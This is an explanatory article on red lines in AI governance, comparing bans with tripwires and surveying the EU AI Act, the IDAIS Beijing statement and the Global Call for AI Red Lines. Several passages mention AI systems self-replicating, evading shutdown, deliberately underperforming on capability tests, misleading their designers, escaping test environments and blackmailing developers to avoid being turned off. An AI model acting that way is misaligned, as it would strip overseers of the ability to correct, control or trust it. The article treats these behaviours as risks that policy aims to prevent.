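# Red lines in AI governance: what they are, how they are chosen, and whether they help when extinction risk is not named

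## What a red line is

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), a red line is a stated limit on what AI systems may do, or on what people may do with them, that is meant to hold whatever the benefit of crossing it. Examples include a ban on social scoring, the ranking of citizens by their behaviour, and a rule that no AI system may decide to launch a nuclear weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to arms control, humanitarian law and the ethics of absolute constraints. The treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines, for example, prohibit certain risks outright rather than trying to manage them. Governments, companies and campaigners now apply the term to AI, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

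### A ban and a tripwire

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* uses the term in its strict sense. The campaign was launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025 and is run by two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. Its organisers define red lines as specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) defined a red line more loosely for the 25 researchers they interviewed, as a limit whose crossing "should trigger a big response by AI developers or governments". This looser kind of limit, usually called a tripwire, calls for a response but leaves open whether anybody did wrong by crossing it, whereas crossing a red line in the campaign's sense is itself a violation.

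Self-replication is a comparatively clear case for a red line because copying is an identifiable act with an identifiable result. An AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. To replicate, it has to get hold of computing power somewhere else, copy the files there and start the copy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that a group of governments commissioned, counts this among the abilities that could let a system keep operating despite attempts to shut it down. "Power-seeking" is a less clear case because, as *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues, it is hard to tell apart from the harmless pursuit of resources for a task that a user has set.

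The Global Call's list of example bans includes one on developing or deploying AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Under this ban, a developer whose tests show that its new model can do this may not release the model, and arguably should not have built it. The ban applies regardless of the model's commercial or scientific value.

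With a tripwire, the same test result starts a procedure. In the general form given by the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), if a model has capability X, the developer must delay deployment or further development until safeguards Y are in place. For self-replication, Y might be tighter security around the weights and constant monitoring of the machines where the model runs. With those safeguards, the developer may proceed with a model that can copy itself; proceeding without them would breach the commitment. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capabilities that might warrant such commitments.

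In practice, red lines and tripwires overlap. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes the safety policies of AI companies as conditional red lines. In the Carnegie Endowment's worked example, which concerns advice on building weapons, a developer that cannot provide the required safeguards should not deploy the model or even store it, so the tripwire amounts to a ban for that developer. A developer that has the safeguards may proceed under a tripwire but not under a red line in the strict sense.

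### Why fix a limit in advance

Most risk management works case by case. In the simplest version, a developer estimates the benefit of releasing a model (B), the probability of serious harm (p) and the size of that harm (H). The developer releases the model if B is larger than p × H, and otherwise looks for precautions that reduce p or H until it is. Every term is open to argument, and a large enough B always justifies release. A red line rules out the option whatever the value of B. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) expresses the same idea as a ranking, placing certain prohibitions above a model's performance or utility. Someone still has to justify each prohibition, but only once, in advance, rather than every time a tempting case comes up.

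The classic argument for limits of this kind comes from the study of war. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) argues that enemies who want to keep a war limited need a stopping place that each can recognise and can expect the other to recognise. The limit therefore has to differ in kind from whatever lies on either side of it. This explains why armies in a limited war stop at a river or a border, or hold back their nuclear weapons even when a small nuclear warhead may do no more damage than artillery. A border works because there is usually no other plausible line nearby. If an army crosses it, the enemy cannot tell where it means to stop, and both sides may end up with a worse limit or none.

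Rival AI developers face a problem similar to that of enemies at war, since each might hold back if it expected the others to. They would know what to expect of one another under the rule "No system copies itself without permission", but not under "Keep the risk moderate". The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. It offers its list of red lines as an "international coordination mechanism" for this purpose. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), Stuart Russell and other members of an expert council similarly say that a good red line should be clear, forbid something obviously unacceptable, and apply in the same way everywhere.

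All-or-nothing limits are also hard to bargain away. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, a blog post, reproduces a passage in which Schelling compares "no nuclears" with "some nuclears". If ten are acceptable, it is hard to explain why eleven are not, and if enemy airfields are fair targets, it is hard to explain why bridges are not. An AI rule that allowed self-replication in sealed tests, then in tests with internet access, then for trusted customers could be eroded in the same way. The analogy is weaker on detection, because each army can see the other cross a river, while a company can cross a line on capabilities unseen inside its own data centre.

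The other consideration in favour of red lines is that they can be agreed early. By the time a model comes near a dangerous threshold, its developer has paid for the training and competitors may be close behind. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies deploying AI may then face pressure to cut back on safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop. People who agree on a limit years earlier do not yet know whom it will hurt. As the Carnegie Endowment paper points out, those who expect a capability soon and those who expect it never can accept the same commitment, since the doubters think it will require little of them beyond some testing.

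The drawback of a fixed limit is that it cannot adapt to the case. Anthropic concedes this in *Claude's new constitution*, which introduces its document on how its Claude models should behave. Bright lines make conduct more predictable and easier to test, but they can misfire in unforeseen situations. A flat ban on self-replication, for example, would stop an engineer from having an AI agent start ten copies of itself to share a long job, and a security team from having a model try to break out of a closed network to test whether the network holds. Allowing exceptions to the ban invites further exceptions. One researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy" in interviews by Field and colleagues, where opinion on red lines was split.

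Both halves of that remark seem right. Rigid rules do the least damage where the forbidden act has few good uses and a mistake would be hard to undo. That is a reason to draw few red lines and leave everything else to judgement. Anthropic does roughly this, relying on the model's judgement for most purposes and keeping what it calls "hard constraints" for a small set of especially high-stakes behaviours.

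### Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

The terms for the harms that red lines guard against are not interchangeable. Extinction is the death of all human beings. "Existential risk" usually also covers outcomes that leave survivors but permanently ruin humanity's prospects. "Catastrophe" includes far smaller events. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, California's SB 53, a state law on the most capable general-purpose models ("frontier models"), sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at events that cause over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths. Extinction would kill more than a hundred million times that number of people. The word "catastrophic" in a policy text therefore does not by itself show whether the drafters had extinction in mind.

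Loss of control is defined by who is in charge rather than by how many people die. Bengio and colleagues define it as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They report that some experts find it plausible that this could end in human extinction, while others think such outcomes implausible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition and adds that even an irreversible loss of control need not lead to extinction or catastrophe. Humanity might survive but be marginalised and no longer control its future.

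Other writers use the term for milder events as well. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets out a scheme with three degrees:

- deviation, where the harm is slight and people can easily put a stop to it
- bounded loss of control, where the harm is severe but people can still interrupt it
- strict loss of control, where the harm is severe and persistent

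*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control to include people passively ceding control to AI systems as well as systems actively undermining it. It also counts autonomous replication among the precursor capabilities worth tracking, which are abilities likely to appear before control is lost.

Catastrophe, extinction and loss of control overlap, but they are not the same. A terrorist group that used a perfectly obedient AI model to design a pandemic would cause a catastrophe, conceivably even extinction, without anyone losing control of the model. A system that nobody can switch off might do limited damage for years, but it might also be the first stage of something that kills everyone. A red line on self-replication addresses the risk from the runaway system but not the risk from the terrorists.

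Policy texts often name one of these outcomes and omit the others. The IDAIS statement warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks", while the Global Call lists engineered pandemics and the erosion of human control but does not use the word "extinction". A ban on unauthorised self-replication forbids the same act whether or not its preamble mentions extinction. Is such a red line still effective if extinction is not the stated reason for it?

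### The texts and whom they bind

Red lines turn up in laws, treaties, political declarations, open letters and company policies, and the same sentence has a different force in each.

A law binds everyone within its jurisdiction, and the state can punish those who break it. The European Union's AI Act bans practices that it classes as an "unacceptable risk", including social scoring and subliminal manipulation. Few binding laws cover the most dangerous capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found only one prohibition relating to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive cyber capability.

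Treaties bind only the states that join them, and apply to companies through the national laws those states pass. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, is the first binding treaty on AI. It requires its parties to keep AI systems compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, without singling out particular technologies. A treaty can also set up an inspectorate, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did. The Global Call's organisers want an AI agreement with its own independent verification body.

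A political declaration is a public commitment by governments that no court can enforce. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation that calls for banning the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. In 2024, the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. A government that goes back on such a statement loses some credibility and perhaps some goodwill. These losses are real but small, which helps to explain why so many governments sign declarations.

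An open letter is a request for others to make a rule, and it binds nobody. More than 300 prominent individuals and over 90 organisations now back the Global Call, a request to governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026. Professional communities sometimes go further and draw lines for themselves. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) considers this option for robotics, where Boston Dynamics, Unitree and other manufacturers have called in an open letter for regulation on the arming of general-purpose robots. Lines that a profession sets for itself can apply across borders, which national laws seldom do, but they may not provide a sufficient legal basis for holding violators to account.

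A company policy binds the company that adopts it for as long as the company chooses to keep it. The most important kind is the frontier safety framework, a published policy specifying which capabilities trigger which safeguards or halts. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most of this remains voluntary. The company writes the threshold, runs many of the tests and may revise the text when it likes. Legislators have begun to limit that freedom. SB 53 requires developers of frontier models in California to publish their risk assessments and the safeguards tied to them.

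## What red lines forbid: uses, behaviours and development

A red line can forbid something people do with AI, something an AI system does, something the system is able to do, or building the system. The choice determines who has to obey the rule and how early anyone can break it. For example, each kind of ban could address the fear of biological weapons.

| Object of the ban | How the line might read | Who must comply | When the breach occurs |
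|---|---|---|---|
| Use | No one may use AI to develop a biological weapon | The person or organisation using the system | When someone puts the system to that purpose |
| Behaviour | No AI system may help anyone design a biological weapon | The developer and whoever operates the system | When the system gives the help |
| Capability | No AI system may be able to give a novice substantial help with such a weapon | The developer | As soon as the model has the ability, even if nobody asks for it |
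| Development | No one may train a model likely to acquire that ability | The developer | When training starts |

Existing texts often blur these categories. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* sorts its examples into uses and behaviours only, and explains behaviours as what AI systems "can do". That wording conflates behaviour with ability, although a system may have an ability for years without using it.

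### Uses by people

The European Union has the most detailed binding bans on uses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* applies the term to the practices listed in Article 5 of the AI Act, which have been illegal since 2 February 2025. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's copy of the original text, contains eight prohibitions. They cover AI systems for:

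- manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques, if this distorts their decisions and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, again with a requirement of significant harm
- social scoring, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated area of life or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour
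- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits (tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts remain legal)
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation
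- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, with three exceptions

The exceptions to the last ban are for finding missing persons and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing terrorist attacks and imminent threats to life; and locating suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Police must get permission from a court or an independent authority beforehand or, in an emergency, request it within 24 hours. The Act's preamble justifies these exceptions by a public interest "the importance of which outweighs the risks", a comparison that a red line in the strict sense is supposed to rule out.

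Much of Article 5 is conditional in this way. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) divides the article's prohibitions into absolute and relative ones. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guidance page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, applying the article requires a case-by-case assessment. The European Commission has published non-binding guidelines to help with this. A company that wants to know whether its advertising software counts as manipulative therefore has to judge what distorts a decision and how much harm is significant.

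Most of the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act cover putting a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, so they apply to both the providers who supply a system and the deployers who use it. The ban on live biometric identification covers only use by or for the police, so selling the equipment is not a breach. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, the highest tier in the Act.

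The Act's narrow wording leaves gaps even in the subjects it covers. The law firm Wiggin notes that the ban on scraping faces does not apply to voice samples, or to image databases used to train AI models but not to identify people. The Act also exempts systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so some of the most powerful users of surveillance technology fall outside it.

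UNESCO's 2021 recommendation is broader than the AI Act. According to the Global Call's organisers, it opposes social scoring and mass surveillance in general, whereas the AI Act prohibits certain consequences of scoring and certain surveillance techniques. This breadth was probably easier to accept because the recommendation carries no penalties. Governments could agree to oppose "mass surveillance" without settling whether the term covers a camera network used to find a kidnapped child.

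The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds two further prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The other covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Neither was in the Commission's proposal of November 2025. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents the member states, proposed the bans in March 2026 in response to "nudifier" apps and AI-generated child abuse material, and the European Parliament proposed an equivalent ban on non-consensual intimate content.

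The new rules set separate tests for providers and deployers. A deployer breaks them only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A provider breaks them by marketing a system intended for that purpose, or one that lacks adequate safeguards where such output is foreseeable and reproducible. An image generator that could produce this material may therefore stay on the market if its filters, refusals and abuse detection are good enough. The preamble also says the prohibition should not stop providers from developing the technical capability.

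An online guide to the Act, *Prohibited AI Practices*, describes Article 5 as a list of practices that no safeguards or consent can make lawful. For the two new bans, this is only formally true. Consent determines whether intimate material is forbidden, and safeguards often determine whether the provider has broken the law, so in practice the provision works much like a tripwire.

The same amendment strengthens enforcement by letting the EU's AI Office inspect the premises of companies it directly supervises and order them to keep relevant documents and give it access to their AI systems. If a company refuses, the Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover, in addition to fines for the violation itself.

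The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) observes that all of the Act's bans concern how AI is applied to people, and none limits what a system may be capable of. The new test for providers comes closest to limiting capabilities, because it depends on what a system's design and capabilities make foreseeable, but the capabilities themselves remain legal.

Bans on uses work best against organisations that regulators can find and fine, and that have a reputation to protect. A regulator can identify a school that uses AI to read its pupils' emotions and make it stop. Someone who plans to release a pathogen has already accepted the risk of far worse than a fine, and the authorities may learn of the plan only after the attack. A ban on using AI for biological weapons would still be worth having, because it would give police and prosecutors grounds to act on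 early evidence, but it cannot be the main protection.

### What a system does

A ban on behaviour covers cases where no person intends anything wrong. In the World Economic Forum article, the expert council gives the example of an AI agent that spies on people through webcams to fulfil a legitimate request. The user did not ask for surveillance, so a rule against misuse would not apply. Under the council's rule, the system must not spy on people even when doing so would help fulfil the request.

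An AI system cannot be fined, so a person or organisation must be responsible for what it does. The council expects rules on human misuse to work mainly through penalties after the event. For rules on AI behaviour, it proposes adding requirements before release, such as a licence or a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a particular application. The developer then has a duty to prevent the prohibited behaviour, though that behaviour occurs only once the system is deployed.

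The council's examples include breaking into computer systems, physically attacking people, impersonating a human and defaming real persons. It admits that some would make poor universal rules because countries define defamation and discrimination differently. Impersonation can be treated as either a behaviour or a use. The council says the system must disclose that it is not human, while the Global Call lists impersonation among the uses, as a ban on deploying systems that deceive users about this. The Global Call's version makes it clearer who must comply, but the council's would also cover a system that starts impersonating people without anyone having planned it.

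One weakness of a rule that AI systems must not help with biological weapons is that such help is hard to define. The council points out that what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. The same explanation of a laboratory method might be routine for a vaccine researcher, useless to a layperson and dangerous if given to a trained microbiologist with bad intentions, and the model usually cannot distinguish between them.

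The other weakness of a ban on behaviour is that a model may comply with it and still hold dangerous knowledge. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and add filters to catch what slips through. But if someone steals a model's weights and trains the refusals away, they can use that knowledge. This is the main argument for banning dangerous capabilities instead.

### What a system is able to do

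The Beijing statement of IDAIS, from March 2024, contains five red lines, and the small words in them matter. Three forbid an ability:

- No system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless humans expressly approve and help. Building new systems of similar or greater ability counts as well.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
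- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other lines.

The fourth line, on power-seeking, concerns behaviour. It forbids any system from taking actions that unduly increase its power and influence. The fifth forbids any system from substantially increasing people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or from violating the biological or chemical weapons conventions. It describes an effect, but the obvious way to check it is to test what the model can add to what a user already knows.

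The red line on deception helps enforce the other four. A test of whether a model can copy itself is of little use if the model can perform badly on purpose. The statement places the burden of proof on developers, who should demonstrate that their systems will not cross the lines, for example through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This standard is demanding because a test can show that a model has an ability, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to prompt it.

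A major advantage of capability bans is that testers can look for a banned ability before a model is released and before anyone is harmed. A model's behaviour can also be evidence of its abilities. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, is "too powerful". By Türk's reasoning, an escape shows that the system has an ability it should not have, whether or not the escape did any damage. According to The Next Web, he also called for independent verification in place of companies' own reports.

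The cost of banning a capability is that harmful and useful abilities are often the same. A model that finds unknown flaws in software can help an attacker to break in or a company to repair its products. A model that understands how viruses spread can support vaccine research. The Global Call's organisers deal with this in their cyber example by forbidding the "uncontrolled release" of agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure, which leaves room for controlled use by defenders. At a minimum, they want this to include three things:

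- AI-assisted mass social engineering, meaning the large-scale theft of credentials by tricking people, at a level that novices could manage
- autonomous attacks that run from start to finish against well-protected critical infrastructure
- the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them

The last of these depends on how good defences are, so whether a model is over the line can change after release as software companies get faster or slower at patching. Such a limit tracks the actual danger better than a fixed test score, but it makes it harder for a developer to know in advance whether a model complies. The words "substantially", "serious" and "consistently" in the Beijing statement raise the same problem, since each needs a number or a procedure before anyone can test for a breach.

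The Global Call's example on weapons of mass destruction also prohibits deployment, in this case of AI systems that help develop these weapons. A company could comply by keeping such a model to itself. This would prevent ordinary customers from misusing it, but a thief or a malicious employee could still put the weights into other hands.

### The act of building it

The strictest red lines apply before there is a finished system to test, as two of the Global Call's examples do. One prohibits developing systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without authorisation. The other prohibits developing any system that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose meaningful control over it.

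The organisers base the second example on the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 text supported by hundreds of experts and dozens of civil society organisations. In their summary, its "termination principle" requires switching off any AI system over which people can no longer guarantee meaningful control. That duty falls on whoever runs the system and arises once control is slipping, when shutdown may no longer be possible. The Global Call's version instead requires the developer to build in the means of termination from the start, so only this version would be of much use against a system that resists being switched off.

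Some company policies also restrict development. The campaign quotes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company would stop developing a model above a critical level of cyber-offence capability until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. This is a tripwire, since work can resume once those are specified. Proposals to ban superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities) would forbid development more completely.

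A ban on development has the best chance of preventing a dangerous model from existing, and so from being stolen. But developers do not know exactly what a training run will produce. Suppose a law forbade training any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. A company might train a general model on scientific literature, test it at the end and find that it had broken the law months earlier. Rules that apply at the start of training therefore have to rely on something visible at that point, such as the amount of computing power or the choice of data. The Beijing statement calls for governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, which would at least help them identify which ones to examine.

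Such substitutes can block safer models and allow more dangerous ones. A small model trained on specialised biological data might be more dangerous than a much larger model trained on everything else, but a limit on computing power alone would stop only the larger one. Development bans also do nothing about models that already exist, including those whose weights anyone can download. They are easiest to defend where testing a finished model would be dangerous, or where nobody would have a chance to correct a mistake. For most other risks, a ban on release combined with strict security lets more of the useful research continue.

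### What twenty jurisdictions have forbidden

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (August 2026) lets readers compare these categories with actual rules in the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. None of the twenty hosts a company that trains frontier models, but all have some influence over how people use them.

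Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 the team searched official gazettes, legal databases and regulators' websites, accepting only original texts. It found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that deal specifically with general-purpose AI or its particular risks. The team recorded each relevant provision and its legal force, and marked an absence as confirmed where a completed search found nothing. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction. The sample was chosen deliberately rather than at random and excludes defence and national security, so the figures describe civilian rules in these jurisdictions and do not generalise to the rest of the world.

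The study divides prohibitions into uses, capabilities and outcomes, which differ slightly from the four categories above. An outcome is a specified harmful result, regardless of anyone's design or intent. Of the 127 prohibitions it found, 90 forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the bans on uses are binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. The United Arab Emirates accounts for 10 of the 24 capability bans, and most of its rules on AI are ethics principles and guidance.

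None of the 127 prohibitions defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect. The rules also don't concentrate on the gravest dangers. In the EU, Brazil, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, all but one of the prohibitions concern manipulation, children's safety or human rights and justice. As noted earlier, only one ban relates to weapons of mass destruction and none covers offensive cyber capability. Only 43% of the prohibitions fall within the six areas of risk on which the Global Call's workshops converged. Eight of the EU's Article 5 provisions fall outside them because surveillance is not one of the six.

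The researchers conclude that national practice does not match an international debate largely focused on capabilities. This somewhat overstates the contrast. The Global Call lists six uses and four behaviours as examples, and several of the uses, such as social scoring, impersonation and the sexual abuse of children, resemble what legislators have already banned. The mismatch is real for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, where a rule that applies only after misuse may come too late.

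The study finds that prohibitions are most common where criminal law or online safety regulation already offered a way to write them. A parliament that has long banned child abuse images can extend the ban to synthetic ones in a few lines, whereas no older statute deals with software that copies itself. Where developers are based probably matters too. A country can punish misuse on its own territory, but it has little influence over a training run in California or Beijing beyond threatening to close its market to the finished product.

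Even when governments are concerned about the same danger, their rules forbid different things. For loss of control, the study found four approaches. Emirati ethics documents rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a switch that stops the system in real time. India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers commit not to proceed under certain conditions. The four approaches share no threshold or trigger, so a developer could comply with one and still breach another.

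## How red lines are chosen

Lists of red lines differ partly because different people draw them up. A red line can come from agreement among experts, negotiation between states, public demand or a single company's decision. Many come from more than one of these sources, and each source favours a different kind of line.

### Who is in the room

Scientists can usually agree on a text faster than governments can. The Beijing statement of IDAIS came out of a March 2024 meeting hosted by the Beijing Academy of AI and the Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Participants in a meeting like this tend to choose dangers that they study and can describe in technical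 terms. That is probably why the Beijing list has a line on models that deceive their testers but none on police use of facial recognition, a subject on which AI scientists have no special authority.

Ministers, diplomats and, increasingly, the heads of AI companies take part in negotiations among states. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that company leaders had seats at the G7 in 2026, and that a new AI for Good Global Commission brings together chief executives and heads of state. Any government can refuse to sign, so these negotiations tend to produce red lines that require little of anyone powerful. At the Seoul summit in 2024, for example, 27 countries and the EU promised to identify thresholds for frontier models but did not set any at the summit.

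The Global Call's organisers had suggested that states endorse some initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Delegations from more than 80 countries attended, and their declaration set out seven "chakras", or pillars, such as democratising access to AI resources. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), one of the two groups behind the campaign, criticised the lack of constraints in the title of its newsletter, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI").

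Public consultations reach far more people. The Future Society, the campaign's other organiser, has a page titled *International AI Governance* that lists a consultation of 10,000 citizens and more than 200 experts for France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, and a survey in which 44 civil society organisations ranked ten possible ways of governing AI. According to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, participants in the summit consultation and in a civil society poll prioritised clear and enforceable red lines. But respondents usually choose among options that the organiser has written, and it is easy to favour red lines before anyone says what they will forbid. Somebody else therefore tends to choose the specific rules after a consultation has endorsed the general principle.

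Elected politicians arguably have the best claim to settle the details of red lines. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global organisation of national parliaments, argues that setting the limit of acceptable risk means judging what a society is willing to accept. Experts can estimate how much a model would help a novice to make a weapon, but they have no special standing to decide how much help is too much.

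When a company draws its own line, its executives, safety researchers and lawyers decide. They need nobody else's agreement, so they can set or change a line quickly. A company tends to choose lines that it knows how to test for and can keep without serious harm to its business. The capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks mostly fit that description, but there are exceptions. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, in early 2026 Anthropic refused to lift two limits in a $200 million contract with the US Department of War, one on domestic mass surveillance and the other on fully autonomous weapons. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter urging their own companies to uphold the same limits. Staff can evidently press for a line too, although management still decides.

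### Six workshops and six domains

The Global Call combines several of these routes. Its organisers asked states to agree on red lines but endorsed no specific one, and presented their list of prohibitions as examples. Scientists and diplomats were to work out the definitions together. To get this started, the organisers convened six workshops in five countries within six months:

- New York in October 2025, alongside the UN General Assembly
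- London in December 2025, at the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law
- Singapore, at the AAAI conference on AI research
- New Delhi in February 2026, during the AI summit
- Paris, at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)
- Paris again, at a conference at Sciences Po held under the G7 label

Officials from the EU, the UK, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark took part, along with civil society leaders and researchers from frontier AI companies. The organisers report that the same six domains "surfaced independently" at every workshop: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety.

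The London workshop produced the fullest public account of how red lines are chosen. On 4 December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met privately in small, facilitated groups. They named risks that they thought nobody should ever permit, then discussed how a red line against each might work. Staff of The Future Society transcribed and anonymised the discussions and analysed them using the software platform deliberAIde. The organisation published the resulting report, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, in February 2026.

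That report lists seven domains. It combines manipulation and children's safety, which are separate in the organisers' six, and adds two more: autonomous control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice. An annex lists manipulation and children's safety separately, which makes eight. All six of the campaign's domains came up in London, but so did others, and the total depends on how the staff grouped what they heard.

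Two other lists help show where agreement is broadest. The Beijing statement came a year and a half before the Global Call. The Inter-Parliamentary Union lists four areas of concern, which it attributes to independent expert assessments.

| Domain | Global Call's summary of six workshops | Athens Roundtable | IDAIS, Beijing | Inter-Parliamentary Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Biological and chemical only |
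| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Children's safety | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Control of critical infrastructure | No | Yes | No | No |
| Human rights and justice | No | Yes | No | No |

The six workshops were less independent than the word "independently" implies. The campaign convened all of them, and several of its partners had close ties to it. The Future Society organises the Athens Roundtable. The New Delhi workshop had the same title as the London report and was part of an event co-hosted by AI Safety Connect and IASEAI. The campaign's two lead organisers were among the speakers. Two co-founders of The Future Society started AI Safety Connect, according to Communications of the ACM. The campaign's website lists Mark Nitzberg,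 IASEAI's interim executive director, as a campaign organiser.

Participants had also seen many of the likely answers beforehand. The London session set out to build on the Global Call, whose short text already mentions engineered pandemics, the large-scale manipulation of people, including children, and the difficulty of keeping meaningful human control. If 76 people who know that text then name the same dangers, this shows that they don't object to the list, but it is weaker evidence that they would have produced it themselves.

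Even the outside lists are not fully independent. Bengio, Hinton and Yao attended the Beijing meeting and later signed the Global Call. The Inter-Parliamentary Union discusses the Call in the same text as its four areas. Other expert processes involve some of the same people. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists participants including Nitzberg, one of the campaign's lead organisers and a co-founder of The Future Society. According to the ICT4Peace Foundation, which co-hosted the report's launch, a Strategic Foresight Group report also finds four categories of extreme risk emerging in policy texts around the world.

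People who belong to the same circle can still be right. The evidence of agreement on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control is fairly good, since all three appear on every list in the table. Legislators in the twenty jurisdictions discussed above worked largely apart from the campaign, and fewer than half of their prohibitions fall within its six domains. A stronger test of agreement would have hosts with no connection to the campaign, participants who had not been sent its text, and outside analysts to sort the results.

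People who agree that a domain needs red lines may also disagree about what to prohibit. In London, some participants wanted to ban models from updating their own weights in real time, accessing large financial and cloud computing services, or communicating covertly with each other. On children's safety, some argued for strict bans, while others warned that these could violate children's freedom of expression or leave them unprepared for a world full of AI. The report states that its red lines "do not represent full consensus among participants".

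### Testing a candidate

The World Economic Forum article of March 2025 spells out its three criteria for a good red line, mentioned earlier, as follows:

- Clarity: the prohibited behaviour is well defined and measurable.
- Obvious unacceptability: a violation does severe harm and clearly goes against what societies regard as acceptable.
- Universality: the line applies in the same way across contexts, countries and times.

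The article, from an expert council, also says that complying with a red line should be difficult enough to advance safety engineering. A line that a developer could satisfy with a simple filter on the model's output would not do this.

The council considers nine possible red lines, without advocating that any of them become law, and says that some fall short. It does not raise doubts about the line on self-replication, which forbids AI systems to copy themselves autonomously. This line is clear enough to test because copying is an identifiable act. It is also universal, because copying a model means the same thing everywhere and no country has a tradition of allowing self-replication that a treaty would have to respect.

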